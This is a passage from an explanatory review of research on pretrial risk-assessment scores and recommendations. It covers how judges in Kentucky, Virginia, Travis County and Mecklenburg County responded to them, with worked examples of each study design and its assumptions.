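Many defendants who received these overrides were still released before trial. If judges overall granted non-financial release to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, as the median judge did, and all of those defendants went free, then another 30 in every 100 must have got out by paying, because 67% were released in total. On these rough assumptions, nearly half of the 63 in every 100 who received a harsh override left jail before trial.

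Stevenson and Doleac also compare what happened with what would have happened had judges always followed the default. They calculate that full adherence would have raised the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, from 63% to 100%. The actual rise of four points was about a ninth of that. (It is a coincidence that the median judge's rate of non-financial release is also 37%.)

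The 37-point figure is best read as an upper limit, for two reasons. It assumes that everyone with a non-financial release order would leave jail, and some don't. Its starting point is also in some doubt, because Stevenson and Doleac give 63% and 67% as the release rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but Stevenson's own study gives the same two figures for all defendants.

If 63% was the release rate for all defendants, the rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants was probably higher, which would have left less room for it to rise. It could not have been much higher, because only about one defendant in ten was high risk. Even if all 10 high-risk defendants in every 100 had stayed in jail, 63 releases among the other 90 would be a rate of 70%. Full adherence would then have raised the rate by 30 points, still several times the actual rise.

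Money bail remained common in Kentucky. *Disparate Justice*, a report from the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, reports that nearly 60% of cases in the state were subject to it. Ashley Spalding, the centre's research director, told The Intercept that judges were overriding the tool's findings.

Kentucky later took the release decision away from judges in some minor cases. Molyneaux dates the automatic release of some low-risk defendants to 2017. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2022) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, most of whom would otherwise have faced financial conditions. The programme cut the average number of people in pretrial detention by more than 25, and Albright detected no effect on rearrest. Automatic release prevents judges from gradually returning to old habits, as they did after HB 463, but it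 also prevents them from acting on warning signs that the rule leaves out.

### What a before-and-after comparison assumes

The simplest before-and-after estimate is a subtraction:

effect of the law = average outcome after − average outcome before

The change in the average release rate after the law equals the law's effect only if the average would have stayed the same without the law. If release rates were already rising or falling, a researcher can extend the earlier trend and measure how far later rates differ from it, but this assumes the trend would have continued.

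This assumption is most believable close to the date of the change. Local crime, attitudes to bail and the makeup of the bench usually change gradually, so they are unlikely to explain a 13-point jump within a few months. They could much more easily explain part of a decline over the next four and a half years. Stevenson's reading that judges' old habits caused the later decline is a natural one, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that HB 463 changed bail orders at first.

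The sharp jump in Kentucky can still mislead, because HB 463 made other changes at the same time. The bill had about 150 pages and 110 sections. As Albright explains, one provision required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, though officers kept some discretion. People who received a citation never reached a bail decision, so they were no longer counted in the release figures.

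As a hypothetical example, suppose that before the law, judges released 63 of every 100 people arrested, including ten arrested for minor offences for which police now issue citations. Without those ten, judges would release 53 of the remaining 90 people, or 59%. The release rate would fall by four percentage points even though no judge had changed a decision.

A shift of that size would hide half of a true eight-point effect, making the law look less effective than it was. It could also help explain why the release rate later fell below its starting level. Adjusting for the recorded charge reduces the problem, but people facing the same charge can still differ in ways that affect whether an officer arrests them. In her 2025 study, Albright left out every offence for which the bill called for a citation.

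A smaller problem is that Kentucky's risk formula changed shortly before the law did. The state used one fixed formula from March 18, 2011, less than three months before HB 463 took effect, until it switched to the PSA. A defendant rated "moderate" in 2009 may therefore not be quite comparable with one rated "moderate" in 2012. This affects comparisons within a risk level more than it affects the overall release rate.

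Early official evaluations of Kentucky's reforms understated rearrest because many cases were still open when officials counted. If a defendant's case had been open for three weeks at that point, an arrest in the fourth week would be missing from the total.

Suppose every case lasts six months and 20% of released defendants are rearrested before their case ends, with the arrests spread evenly over the six months. A reform begins on January 1, and officials count rearrests on June 30. People released in early January have been at risk for almost six months, and people released in late June for almost no time. The average is three months, so officials find a rearrest rate of about 10%. If they compare this with the 20% rate among the previous year's defendants, whose cases have all closed, the reform seems to have halved rearrests even though it had no effect.

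Dropping the open cases doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining cases are the ones that closed quickly, so their defendants had less time to be rearrested. Researchers can instead wait until nearly all the cases have closed, or count rearrests over the same number of days for every defendant. Waiting is hard when a legislature wants to know within a year whether its reform is working.

### Who benefited from the default

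Judges overrode the default at different rates for Black and white defendants with the same risk level, although it applied equally to both. Albright examined 383,080 initial bail decisions that 563 judges made for male defendants between July 2009 and June 2013. About 79% of the decisions concerned white men and 21% Black men. Non-financial release became more common after the law, but the gap between white and Black defendants widened. Black defendants were less likely to receive non-financial release than white defendants with the same risk level.

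To find out where this difference came from, Albright estimated an equation separately for each risk level. In its simplest form it is:

b = α + φ₁·After + φ₂·Black + φ₃·(Black × After) + ε

Here b is 1 if the judge grants non-financial release and 0 otherwise. After is 1 for decisions made after HB 463 took effect, Black is 1 for a Black defendant, and ε covers everything the equation leaves out. The coefficient φ₂ is the racial gap before the law, and φ₃ is the change in that gap after it. If non-financial release rose from 30% to 45% for white defendants and from 28% to 38% for Black defendants, φ₂ would be −2 percentage points and φ₃ would be −5.

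Albright then adjusted for the charges and the defendant's characteristics and criminal history, to approximate what the judge knew. Next, she narrowed the comparison to decisions the same judge made in the same month.

| Comparison within a risk level | Low risk | Moderate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | Gap widens after the law | Gap widens after the law |
| Adjusting for charges, characteristics and record | Little difference to the result | Little difference to the result |
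| Also comparing decisions by the same judge in the same month | Most of the widening disappears | A widening remains |

Among low-risk defendants, the gap between Black and white defendants widened mostly because some judges responded to the law more than others. Judges in counties with a larger white population moved further towards the new default than judges in counties with a larger Black population. This can widen the statewide gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

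In two hypothetical counties, judges initially grant non-financial release to 30% of both white and Black defendants. The first county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and its judge raises the rate to 50% for everyone. The second has 50 of each, and its judge raises the rate to 35% for everyone. Across both counties, about 45% of white defendants and 38% of Black defendants now receive non-financial release, a gap of seven points, even though neither judge distinguishes by race.

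Albright offers two hypotheses about why counties differed, both left for later work. Kentucky's larger counties, which have a higher share of Black residents, may attract more experienced judges, who may be less willing to change their practice because of a statute. Judges who had seen more of the people they released miss court or get arrested again may also have been more reluctant to follow a lenient default.

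The result for moderate-risk defendants is harder to attribute to geography. After the law, the same judge in the same month was more likely to override the default for a Black defendant than for a white one, even after Albright's adjustments. She found no such gap before the law. She suggests that judges expected more misconduct from a Black defendant labeled "moderate" than from a white defendant with the same label.

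Her evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Judges also heard details of the alleged incident over the phone that may not appear in the court data. If those details had always differed by race, they should have produced a gap before June 2011 too. But judges may have granted non-financial release to so few moderate-risk defendants of either race before then that there was little room for a gap. The citation rule may also have changed which Black and white defendants reached a judge.

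This analysis measures bail orders, although Molyneaux summarises the result as a difference in pretrial release. The comparison shows that the additional overrides were unequal, but not whether they were accurate.

Stevenson, by contrast, found that HB 463 had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she allowed for different trends across regions of the state. This fits Albright's finding that much of the widening in the racial gap arose between judges in different places. The remaining disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because Stevenson measured who stayed in jail, while Albright measured who had to pay to leave. If many moderate-risk Black defendants managed to pay, judges could demand cash bail from them more often without much changing the overall detention gap.

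## Separating the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score

HB 463 made risk levels a required part of the bail call and also recommended release. Judges may therefore have set cash bail less often because they learned more about risk, or because the legislature had told them what to do with information they already had. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright tries to separate these explanations, and estimates that the recommendation alone raised non-financial release by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

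Few studies can separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score, because courts usually introduce the two together. Albright cites David Hausman's finding that release rates in immigration detention fell by half after the government's risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so either change could have caused the fall. In Kentucky, by contrast, pretrial officers calculated risk levels the same way before and after HB 463 took effect on June 8, 2011.

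### Defendants on each side of the cutoff

Albright used the first bail decision in each case that Kentucky district judges handled between March 18, 2011, and June 30, 2013. She describes a sample of about 131,000 cases, although her main regression table lists 142,466. The court data, like the phone calls, gave only risk levels, so she recalculated each defendant's score from the items on the checklist.

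Her simplest comparison uses everyone in the sample. It takes the change in non-financial release among low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracts the change among high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing:

effect = (after − before, low and moderate risk) − (after − before, high risk)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all defendants equally, such as a general shift away from cash bail. The rate of non-financial release still rises by 15 to 17 percentage points, depending on what Albright adjusts for, from a starting rate of 31%. This means judges granted non-financial release about 50% more often than before.

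The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 percentage points at a score of 0, from a base of 60%, and 10.1 points at a score of 13, from a base of 18%.

A weakness of this comparison is that high-risk defendants differ greatly from people with no criminal record, and something else in June 2011 might have affected the two groups differently. Albright found no sign that their release rates were diverging before the law, but she had less than three months of data from that period.

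She therefore also compared defendants close to the cutoff. Defendants with 13 and 14 points pose almost the same risk according to the checklist, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 was recommended for release. She fitted a trend in the rate of non-financial release across the scores on each side of the cutoff, then measured the gap between the two trends at the cutoff.

After the law, the jump was 12.7 percentage points. Judges granted non-financial release to 16% of defendants with 14 points, so being just below the cutoff raised a defendant's chances of non-financial release by about 80%.

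We can't attribute all of that to the recommendation, because two other things change at the cutoff. The officer describes a defendant with 14 points as high risk and one with 13 as moderate risk. Also, about 60% of defendants just above the cutoff have a prior felony conviction, compared with 40% of those just below it.

Both of these differences existed before June 2011, when there was no recommendation. The jump at the cutoff during that period was 6.5 points. Subtracting it from the later jump leaves the part that began with the law.

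| Period | What differs at the cutoff | Jump in non-financial release |
|---|---|---|
| After the law | Risk label, felony records and recommendation | 12.7 points |
| Before the law | Risk label and felony records | 6.5 points |
| Difference | Recommendation | 6.2 points |

An increase of 6.2 percentage points is nearly 40% of the 16% rate at a score of 14. Economists call this method differences-in-discontinuities. It allows defendants on either side of the cutoff to differ, as long as those differences have the same effect in both periods.

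After the law, the rate at which judges granted non-financial release rose by 10 to 20 percentage points for defendants scoring below the cutoff of 14. It barely changed for those scoring 14 or above.

The estimate for the period before the law is much less precise because it uses so few weeks of data. For example, only 22 defendants had a score of 18 in that period. In a 2024 draft by Albright, the jumps were 13.7 and 6.1 points, which made the difference 7.6 points, or almost 50%. The direction of the result is the same in both versions, but its size depends somewhat on the details of the analysis.

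### Whether judges already knew the risk level

The subtraction isolates the recommendation's effect only if judges used risk levels as much before the law as after it. The court data don't record whether officers told judges the risk level when doing so was optional. If some judges first heard it because of HB 463, part of the 6.2 points is due to the risk level itself.

Let ω be the share of cases in which judges used the risk level before the law. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F the effect of the difference in felony records. The two jumps are then:

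after the law: R + L + F = 12.7

before the law: ωL + F = 6.5

Subtracting one from the other gives R + (1 − ω)L = 6.2. If judges always use the level, ω is 1, so the recommendation accounts for the full 6.2 points.

To estimate ω, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, between 5 and 6 points. The label changes there but the recommendation doesn't, since neither group had a recommendation before the law and both had the same one afterwards. Being labeled "low" instead of "moderate" raised non-financial release by 9.9 percentage points after the law and 7.9 before it. If the label had its full effect whenever judges used it, they used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 0.80).

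If a felony record only makes judges stricter, F cannot be negative, so with ω at 0.80 the second equation limits L to 8.1 points. At most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points, could be included in the estimate. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives the 30% to 40% range.

That range is narrower than the real uncertainty because it treats 80% as exact. The calculation also assumes that judges used risk levels equally often at both cutoffs, and that judges who ignored risk levels before the law responded to them afterward like everyone else. Molyneaux states that many judges chose not to use the tool while it was optional, which suggests a lower figure.

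By the same equations, if felony records had no effect at the cutoff and judges had used risk levels in only 51% of cases (6.5 ÷ 12.7), the label could explain the entire jump and the recommendation none of it. That rate is far below Albright's estimate, but three months of noisy data cannot completely rule it out.

Another of her checks doesn't depend on ω. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who scored 0, about 7% of all cases. These defendants had no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases, so a judge would have known they were low risk without hearing the label. Their rate of non-financial release still rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a base of 66%.

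This is good evidence that the recommendation had some effect of its own. It is weaker evidence of how large that effect was near the cutoff, where defendants have long records and judges may learn more from the risk label.

### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that a release that went badly did less damage to the judge's reputation if the judge had followed a recommendation. If a judge releases someone without cash bail and that person commits a crime, the public can see the mistake. If the judge sets cash bail and the person stays in jail, nobody can tell whether release would have been safe. If the person pays bail and then commits a crime, the judge's caution looks justified. Judges who worry about their reputations therefore have a reason to set cash bail even when they think the risk is modest.

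A recommendation from the legislature weakens that reason. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) quotes Albright as saying that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Albright expresses this as a comparison of two expected costs:

cost of non-financial release = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

cost of cash bail = chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

The judge picks the option with the lower expected loss. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released without cash bail, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if cash bail is set. On an arbitrary scale, the judge assigns a loss of 10 to the blame for misconduct and 3 to detention. Release without cash bail then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and cash bail has an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the judge sets cash bail.

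If a recommendation for release reduces the blame for misconduct from 10 to 7, the expected blame from non-financial release falls from 2 to 1.4 and the judge grants it, even though the judge still thinks the chance of misconduct is 20%.

Non-financial release increased at low and moderate risk and did not change at high risk, as this account predicts, but several other explanations predict the same pattern.

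### Other reasons judges might have followed the advice

Judges may have treated the recommendation as information about the defendant. If it conveyed only that the risk level was low or moderate, judges who already knew the level would have learned nothing from it and would not have changed their decisions. The rise at the cutoff and the rise among people with a score of 0 both count against this version of the explanation.

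But judges could have learned something about the risk levels from the recommendation. "Moderate" places a defendant between "low" and "high" without giving a probability of misconduct. A judge who had assumed that 40% of moderate-risk defendants would commit misconduct might lower that estimate after learning that the legislature wanted them released. Albright's model leaves out this kind of learning, and she has no measure of what judges believed. Such learning seems less likely for first-time misdemeanor defendants, whose low risk was already plain, yet the rise among them was about as large as in the whole sample.

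Research on sentencing also suggests that advice affects judges' decisions apart from the facts of a case. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who studied cases in which arithmetic mistakes had made the recommended guideline sentence too high or too low. These mistakes changed the sentences that judges imposed, even among otherwise similar cases. A judge who didn't notice the mistake may still have taken the number as a sign of how serious the case was.

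Judges may also have followed the recommendation to avoid giving a reason for departing from it. HB 463 introduced that duty on the same day as the recommendation and for the same defendants, so neither of Albright's comparisons can separate their effects. A few words to the pretrial officer were enough, so effort probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But these calls lasted only minutes, and a small inconvenience might sway an undecided judge. Some judges may also have been uncomfortable having no good reason to give.

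A change in norms is harder to assess. If Kentucky's judges had become more sceptical of cash bail in general in mid-2011, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, and they did not. But some judges may have come to see non-financial release as the proper decision for low- and moderate-risk defendants because a statute now said so. Albright's data don't show whether judges followed the recommendation out of this sense of duty or because it protected them from blame.

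The blame account also doesn't easily explain why the law's effect had faded by early 2016. If the legislature's advice protected judges from blame in 2011, it should have kept doing so, unless they found that it protected them less than they had expected. The decline would be easier to explain if judges paid close attention to the law when it was new and gradually less afterward. Other changes over those years could also have caused the decline, and Albright's data stop in 2013.

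Differences between judges weakly support the blame account. The 2025 version of the paper gives no results by race, but Albright's 2024 draft reports that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mostly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it. She suggests that the recommendation gave judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. However, she did not measure political cover, and the explanations in her 2019 paper could also explain this pattern.

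A stronger test would vary how much blame a judge faces while keeping the recommendation the same. Elections come close to this, and *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking reelection follow recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote.

The best-supported conclusion for Kentucky is the broader one in Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions". That cost could include blame, the effort of explaining an override, or unease at departing from a statute.

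### Measuring reliance on advice

Kentucky shows why it can be useful to split reliance in two. Let D(0) be the judge's decision with neither score nor recommendation, D(S) the decision with the score alone, and D(S, R) the decision with both. Then:

D(S, R) − D(0) = [D(S) − D(0)] + [D(S, R) − D(S)]

The first bracket is reliance on the score, and the second is the additional effect of the recommendation. If a study shows some judges a sheet with both and shows other judges nothing, it measures only the total effect. To separate the two, it would need a third group of cases in which judges see the score but no recommendation.

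Whether a tool improves decisions depends partly on which of these effects it has. Judges who learn from a score may get better at telling risky defendants from safe ones, but if a recommendation only makes them expect less blame when a release goes wrong, they will release more people while ranking defendants as before. The additional people released will be those the judge already considered the next safest. Misconduct would then tend to rise along with releases, as Stevenson found in Kentucky, although her result doesn't show which effect was responsible.

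The distinction between a score and a recommendation also affects how to interpret an override. A judge who sets cash bail against a recommendation may fully accept the tool's estimate of the defendant's risk but fear the consequences of a bad outcome more than the legislature does. A clearer recommendation might change that judge's decision where a more accurate score might not.

Officials who want more releases could instead adjust the scores, for example by labeling more people "low risk". Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), in *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, warn that manipulating predictions this way makes them less informative and can lead decision-makers to ignore them. Kentucky's legislature avoided that problem by leaving the risk calculation alone and stating its preference in a separate recommendation.

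The size of the effect may be specific to Kentucky. Judges there made these decisions by phone, without the defendant present and before any prosecutor had reviewed the charges. Albright listened to eight sample calls on the state's website in 2019, and they contained little beyond the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and a police account of the incident. A recommendation might influence judges less in a courtroom where lawyers argue for and against release. Albright also measured only the initial bail order, which a judge could revise if the defendant had not paid within 24 hours.

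## Rollouts in Virginia, Texas and North Carolina

Other places have repeated parts of Kentucky's experience. When Travis County, Texas, began scoring defendants in January 2013, judges granted more releases without cash bail, but only for two months. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, saw a larger and longer-lasting change in 2014, mostly at hearings where nobody had the score. Virginia's evidence on bail is easy to confuse with its better-known evidence on the sentencing of people convicted of felonies, where judges may lawfully weigh much more than risk.

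### Virginia's sentencing score

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and increased sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, the state set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. A new sentencing commission built a score to identify those least likely to reoffend, and courts across the state began using it on July 1, 2002.

The score covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison. It used their age, gender, job, marital status, offence and criminal record to predict a new felony conviction within three years. A prosecutor or probation officer added up the points and, if the total fell below a cutoff, ticked a box recommending "alternative punishment". This meant probation or a shorter jail sentence for someone facing prison, and a sentence without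 custody for someone facing jail. Researchers call both diversion.

Virginia's judges could ignore a recommendation for diversion without explaining why. They had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines, but for a low-risk offender, both diversion and the original jail or prison term were within the guidelines. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, had to give a reason for setting cash bail.

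Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score, but they detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Their 2019 working paper describes two main comparisons.

One analysis compares people just below the cutoff, who got the recommendation, with people just above it, who did not. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were alike in age, race, criminal record and guideline sentence, so the recommendation is the likely cause.

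The other compares sentences before and after July 2002 for people eligible for the score, and subtracts the change among people who were not eligible. This difference was close to zero. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the diversion rate among eligible people slipped from 34% to 33%, and the share who went to jail or prison rose from 81% to 82%. (The two shares add up to more than 100% because a shorter jail sentence can count as diversion.)

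Both results can be true if judges treated a missing tick as a reason to be stricter. Suppose that without the score, judges would divert 34% of every group, and that the score puts a tick beside half the defendants. If judges then divert 44% of the people with a tick and 22% of those without one, the overall rate barely changes, to 33%, even though a tick doubles a person's chance of diversion compared with having none.

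Some evidence suggests that judges shifted punishment in this way. The working paper estimates that sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of eligible people with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges therefore relied on the score to some extent, although the totals hardly changed.

Judges still overrode most of the tool's recommendations. Courts diverted 44% of the people recommended for diversion. The median judge diverted about 40%, the strictest around 20% and the most lenient almost 70%. Some judges may have wanted to divert more people but had no treatment programme or other alternative nearby. That can't be the whole explanation, because diversion rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

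Also, not all of these decisions were the judge's own. Most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers often agreed on a sentence for the judge to approve. Court staff completed the score in only about 70% of apparently eligible cases, and the commission told Stevenson and Doleac that staff were more likely to skip it when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

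### Why an override at sentencing differs from one at bail

The difference is clearest for age. Being under 30 added 13 points to the Virginia score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times before added nine. Young defendants were therefore much less likely to be recommended for leniency, but judges and prosecutors were often lenient with them anyway.

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | Actual | If judges had always followed the score |
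|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | Up 12% | Up 53% |

A judge who keeps a 20-year-old out of prison may agree that he is likely to reoffend, but think him too immature to deserve the usual punishment. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Sentencing judges may also consider how much punishment a crime deserves and whether the person can be rehabilitated. At a bail hearing, by contrast, the reason to detain someone is to prevent missed court dates or new crimes. Leniency that is legitimate at sentencing could therefore count as a forecasting mistake at bail.

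Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to show some of the same reluctance to jail young people at bail hearings, though they did not test this. If they are right, studies that count every release of a risky young defendant as a prediction error exaggerate how badly judges predict.

This leniency may also help explain why the score did not reduce reoffending. In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimate a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, but they conclude only that there is no robust evidence of a fall. Another reason is that reoffending is hard to predict. Even their own model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

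White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the score widened the racial gap in sentences across the state, though they could not rule out a 12% increase in sentence length for Black defendants relative to white defendants. The gap widened in the courts where the risk assessment had the most influence. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Albright found a similar difference in leniency among moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky.

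Virginia began using a separate risk score for sex offenders in July 2001. A high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score could lower it. Yet after courts adopted the score, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%, compared with the trend in other cases. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency easier to defend if the person reoffended, which fits Albright's account of blame. The estimates come from a small group, since sex offenders made up only 3% of felony cases.

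Over time, judges appeared to use the nonviolent score less. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find it useful.

### A randomized rollout of bail guidelines in Virginia

Virginia uses a different tool for bail decisions, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI). It scores eight factors, including pending charges, missed court dates and a history of drug abuse, and sorts people into five risk levels. Until 2013 the state had no rule for turning a risk level into a recommendation, so pretrial officers used their own judgement. It then tested the Praxis, a grid that combines the risk level with the type of charge to recommend a form of release and a level of supervision.

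In *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines*, Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2015) tested the grid by randomly assigning Virginia's 29 pretrial agencies to four groups. One group received the Praxis, one received training in a new way of supervising defendants, one received both, and one neither. The trial ran for a year from July 2013.

All 29 agencies were already using the VPRAI, so the trial kept the score the same and changed the advice based on it. This design comes closer than most rollouts to isolating a recommendation's effect. But the Praxis agencies also received training for staff and other court officials, along with regular visits and support, and the trial can't separate the grid's effect from the effect of this help.

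| | Agencies without the Praxis | Agencies with the Praxis |
|---|---|---|
| Officer recommended release without payment | 23.9% | 37.6% |
| Judge granted release without payment at the first appearance | 8.9% | 14.5% |

Officers in the Praxis groups followed the grid about 80% of the time. When they departed from it, they almost always opposed a release that the grid recommended. The officers' advice became more lenient by 13.7 percentage points, and judges' decisions became more lenient by 5.6 points.

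According to the evaluation's summary, judges released people in the Praxis groups 1.9 times more often. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of people released for each person not released, adjusted for risk level, charge, race, sex and age. Based on the percentages in the table, judges released people in the Praxis groups 1.6 times as often (14.5% ÷ 8.9%).

Most of the effect may have come through the officers' recommendations. When Danner and colleagues also adjusted for those recommendations, the odds ratio for the Praxis groups fell from 1.89 to 1.36. The rest of the effect could reflect the training of other court officials or preexisting differences between the courts.

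Across all the groups, judges and officers agreed in 76.5% of cases, but mostly because both opposed release without payment. The evaluation's counts imply that officers recommended such release for 7,818 people and judges granted it to 2,289 of them, or 29%. Judges also granted it to 695 of the 18,624 people for whom officers advised against it, or 4%. Both favoured it so seldom that they would have agreed in about 66% of cases by chance.

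Danner and colleagues analysed more than 26,000 bail decisions but randomized only 29 agencies, so random assignment offers less protection against chance differences than the number of cases suggests. If courts' usual release rates typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points, splitting the agencies into groups of 14 and 15 would often leave a gap of about two points by chance. If they typically differ by 10 points, the chance gap would be nearly four, and a difference of 5.6 points would be much less convincing. Adjusting for each court's release rate before the experiment would have helped to show whether chance explains the difference, but the analysis did not do this.

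Missing data also make the size of the effect less certain. The tables include a judge's decision for 91% of the cases in the Praxis groups but only 74% of those in the other groups. The difference between the groups would disappear only if judges had released about 31% of the people missing from the non-Praxis groups, which seems unlikely because that is more than three times the rate in the recorded cases.

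Among supervised defendants, those in the Praxis groups were somewhat less likely to miss court or be arrested again. This result is harder to interpret because the Praxis also affected who was released and how closely officers supervised them. Supervised defendants in the Praxis groups may therefore have differed from the other supervised defendants from the start.

### Two months in Travis County

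On January 14, 2013, Travis County, which includes Austin, began using the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool for most people booked into jail. Before then, it had used a research-based risk score only in a short pilot. Officers interviewed each defendant and added up points for age, missed court dates, earlier jail terms, employment, housing and drug abuse. They often used the score to make a recommendation, and when they recommended release, they told the judge.

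Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, estimate that introducing risk assessment scores raised non-financial release by 6.5% and lowered pretrial detention by 8.5%. Neither effect lasted more than two months.

These are relative changes. In the 2018 working paper, non-financial release rose 3 to 5 percentage points, from a little under two-thirds, and detention for more than two days fell about 3 points, from roughly 35%. Travis County's judges were already releasing most people without payment, so they had less room to change than judges in Kentucky or Virginia.

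The method resembles Albright's cutoff comparison in Kentucky, with the booking date in place of the risk score. In simplified form, the equation is:

outcome = β₀ + β₁·After + f(days from January 14) + controls + ε

After equals 1 for people booked on or after January 14 and 0 for others, f is the gradual trend on each side of that date, and β₁ is the jump between the two trends. The controls include the defendant's age, race and sex, the court, and the severity of the charge.

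This works if nothing else that affects bail changed abruptly on the same date. The county did not announce the exact date, and people are unlikely to time an arrest around a scoring policy. The number of bookings did not jump, and the defendants' characteristics hardly changed. Sloan and colleagues also repeated the analysis with false start dates before January 2013. About 2% of these produced as large a rise in non-financial release as the real date did, and about 4% produced as large a fall in detention.

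The jump is an average over everyone booked, including about 20% who had no recorded score. If the policy affected only people with scores, its effect on them was about a quarter larger than this average.

Poor defendants seem to have gained most. The estimated effects for people the county classed as indigent were two to three times those for others, although the difference could be due to chance. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not rise. Nonviolent arrests may have risen by about one percentage point, but this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

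Sloan and colleagues can only suggest reasons for the short-lived effect. Judges and pretrial staff had received training around the start date, and they may have paid close attention to the score while it was new. Judges may then have lost interest. Officers may also have recommended fewer releases after the first weeks, which would have reduced non-financial release even if judges responded to each recommendation as before.

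### Mecklenburg County, where magistrates changed without the score

Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, used Virginia's VPRAI from 2011 until June 2014, when it switched to the PSA. Around the same time, the county trained magistrates and judges in risk-based decisions and encouraged them to presume release without payment for all but high-risk defendants. County leadership changed soon afterwards, which led to more new policies.

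Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) studied these changes for the research organisation MDRC, in the same series as its New Jersey evaluation. They used monthly figures from January 2012 to May 2014 to forecast what would have happened without the reforms, then compared this with what happened. Among people arrested in December 2014, 40% had money bail, compared with a forecast of 51%, and 47% were released without payment or supervision, compared with a forecast of 37%.

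The PSA itself can't have caused much of this. A magistrate sees each person shortly after arrest, and anyone still in custody then goes before a judge, usually on the next business day. Staff prepare the PSA report between the two hearings, so the magistrate never has it. Yet 57% of people were still detained after the magistrate's hearing, compared with a forecast of 73%.

After June 2014, magistrates were releasing many people who would once have reached a judge, so Redcross and colleagues could not simply compare judges' decisions before and after that date. They looked instead at domestic violence cases, in which the law requires a judge to make the first decision. Judges set money bail in 51% of those cases, compared with a forecast of 54%. Judges with the PSA therefore changed much less than magistrates without it. But domestic violence cases are unusual, and these judges had already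 been seeing VPRAI results for three years, so the comparison is weak evidence about courts that have never used a score.

A second report on Mecklenburg County found that the use of money bail fell 13 percentage points below forecast for low-risk people, 6 points for moderate-risk people and 3 points for high-risk people. The magistrates who made most of the changes had only the charge, the criminal history and the arresting officer's report, not the PSA score. That information was apparently enough for them to direct much of their new leniency towards people whom the PSA would have rated low risk, so the larger drop for low-risk people is not good evidence that officials were using the score.

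At first appearances, judges' decisions matched the PSA recommendation in 61.5% of cases, were more lenient in 24.2%, and were stricter in 14.3%. The matching rule was generous because it counted supervised and unsupervised release as the same decision. Black and white defendants with the same risk level received money bail at nearly equal rates before and after the change.

The extra releases mostly spared people a day or two in jail, and the share held for more than ten days hardly changed. Missed court dates stayed close to the forecast. The rate of new charges before the case ended was slightly above the forecast, at 27.7% against 25.3%, but by then the courts were also handling a higher proportion of felony cases.

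### What each comparison assumes

| Rollout | Comparison | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing, cutoff | People just below and just above the cutoff | Staff did not adjust scores to put particular people on one side |
| Virginia sentencing, before and after | Change among eligible people minus change among others | Both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend |
| Virginia bail | Agencies with and without the Praxis | Random assignment made 29 agencies similar enough |
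| Travis County | People booked just before and just after the start date | Nothing else changed abruptly that day |
| Mecklenburg County | Actual figures and a forecast from earlier months | The earlier trend would have continued |

The Travis County design is the most convincing of the three bail studies for effects in the first few weeks. It does not need a forecast far beyond the start date, and the same method could be tested on dates when nothing happened. But the county introduced the score, the officers' advice and the training together, so the jump measures their combined effect. The design also can't establish the policy's effect six months later.

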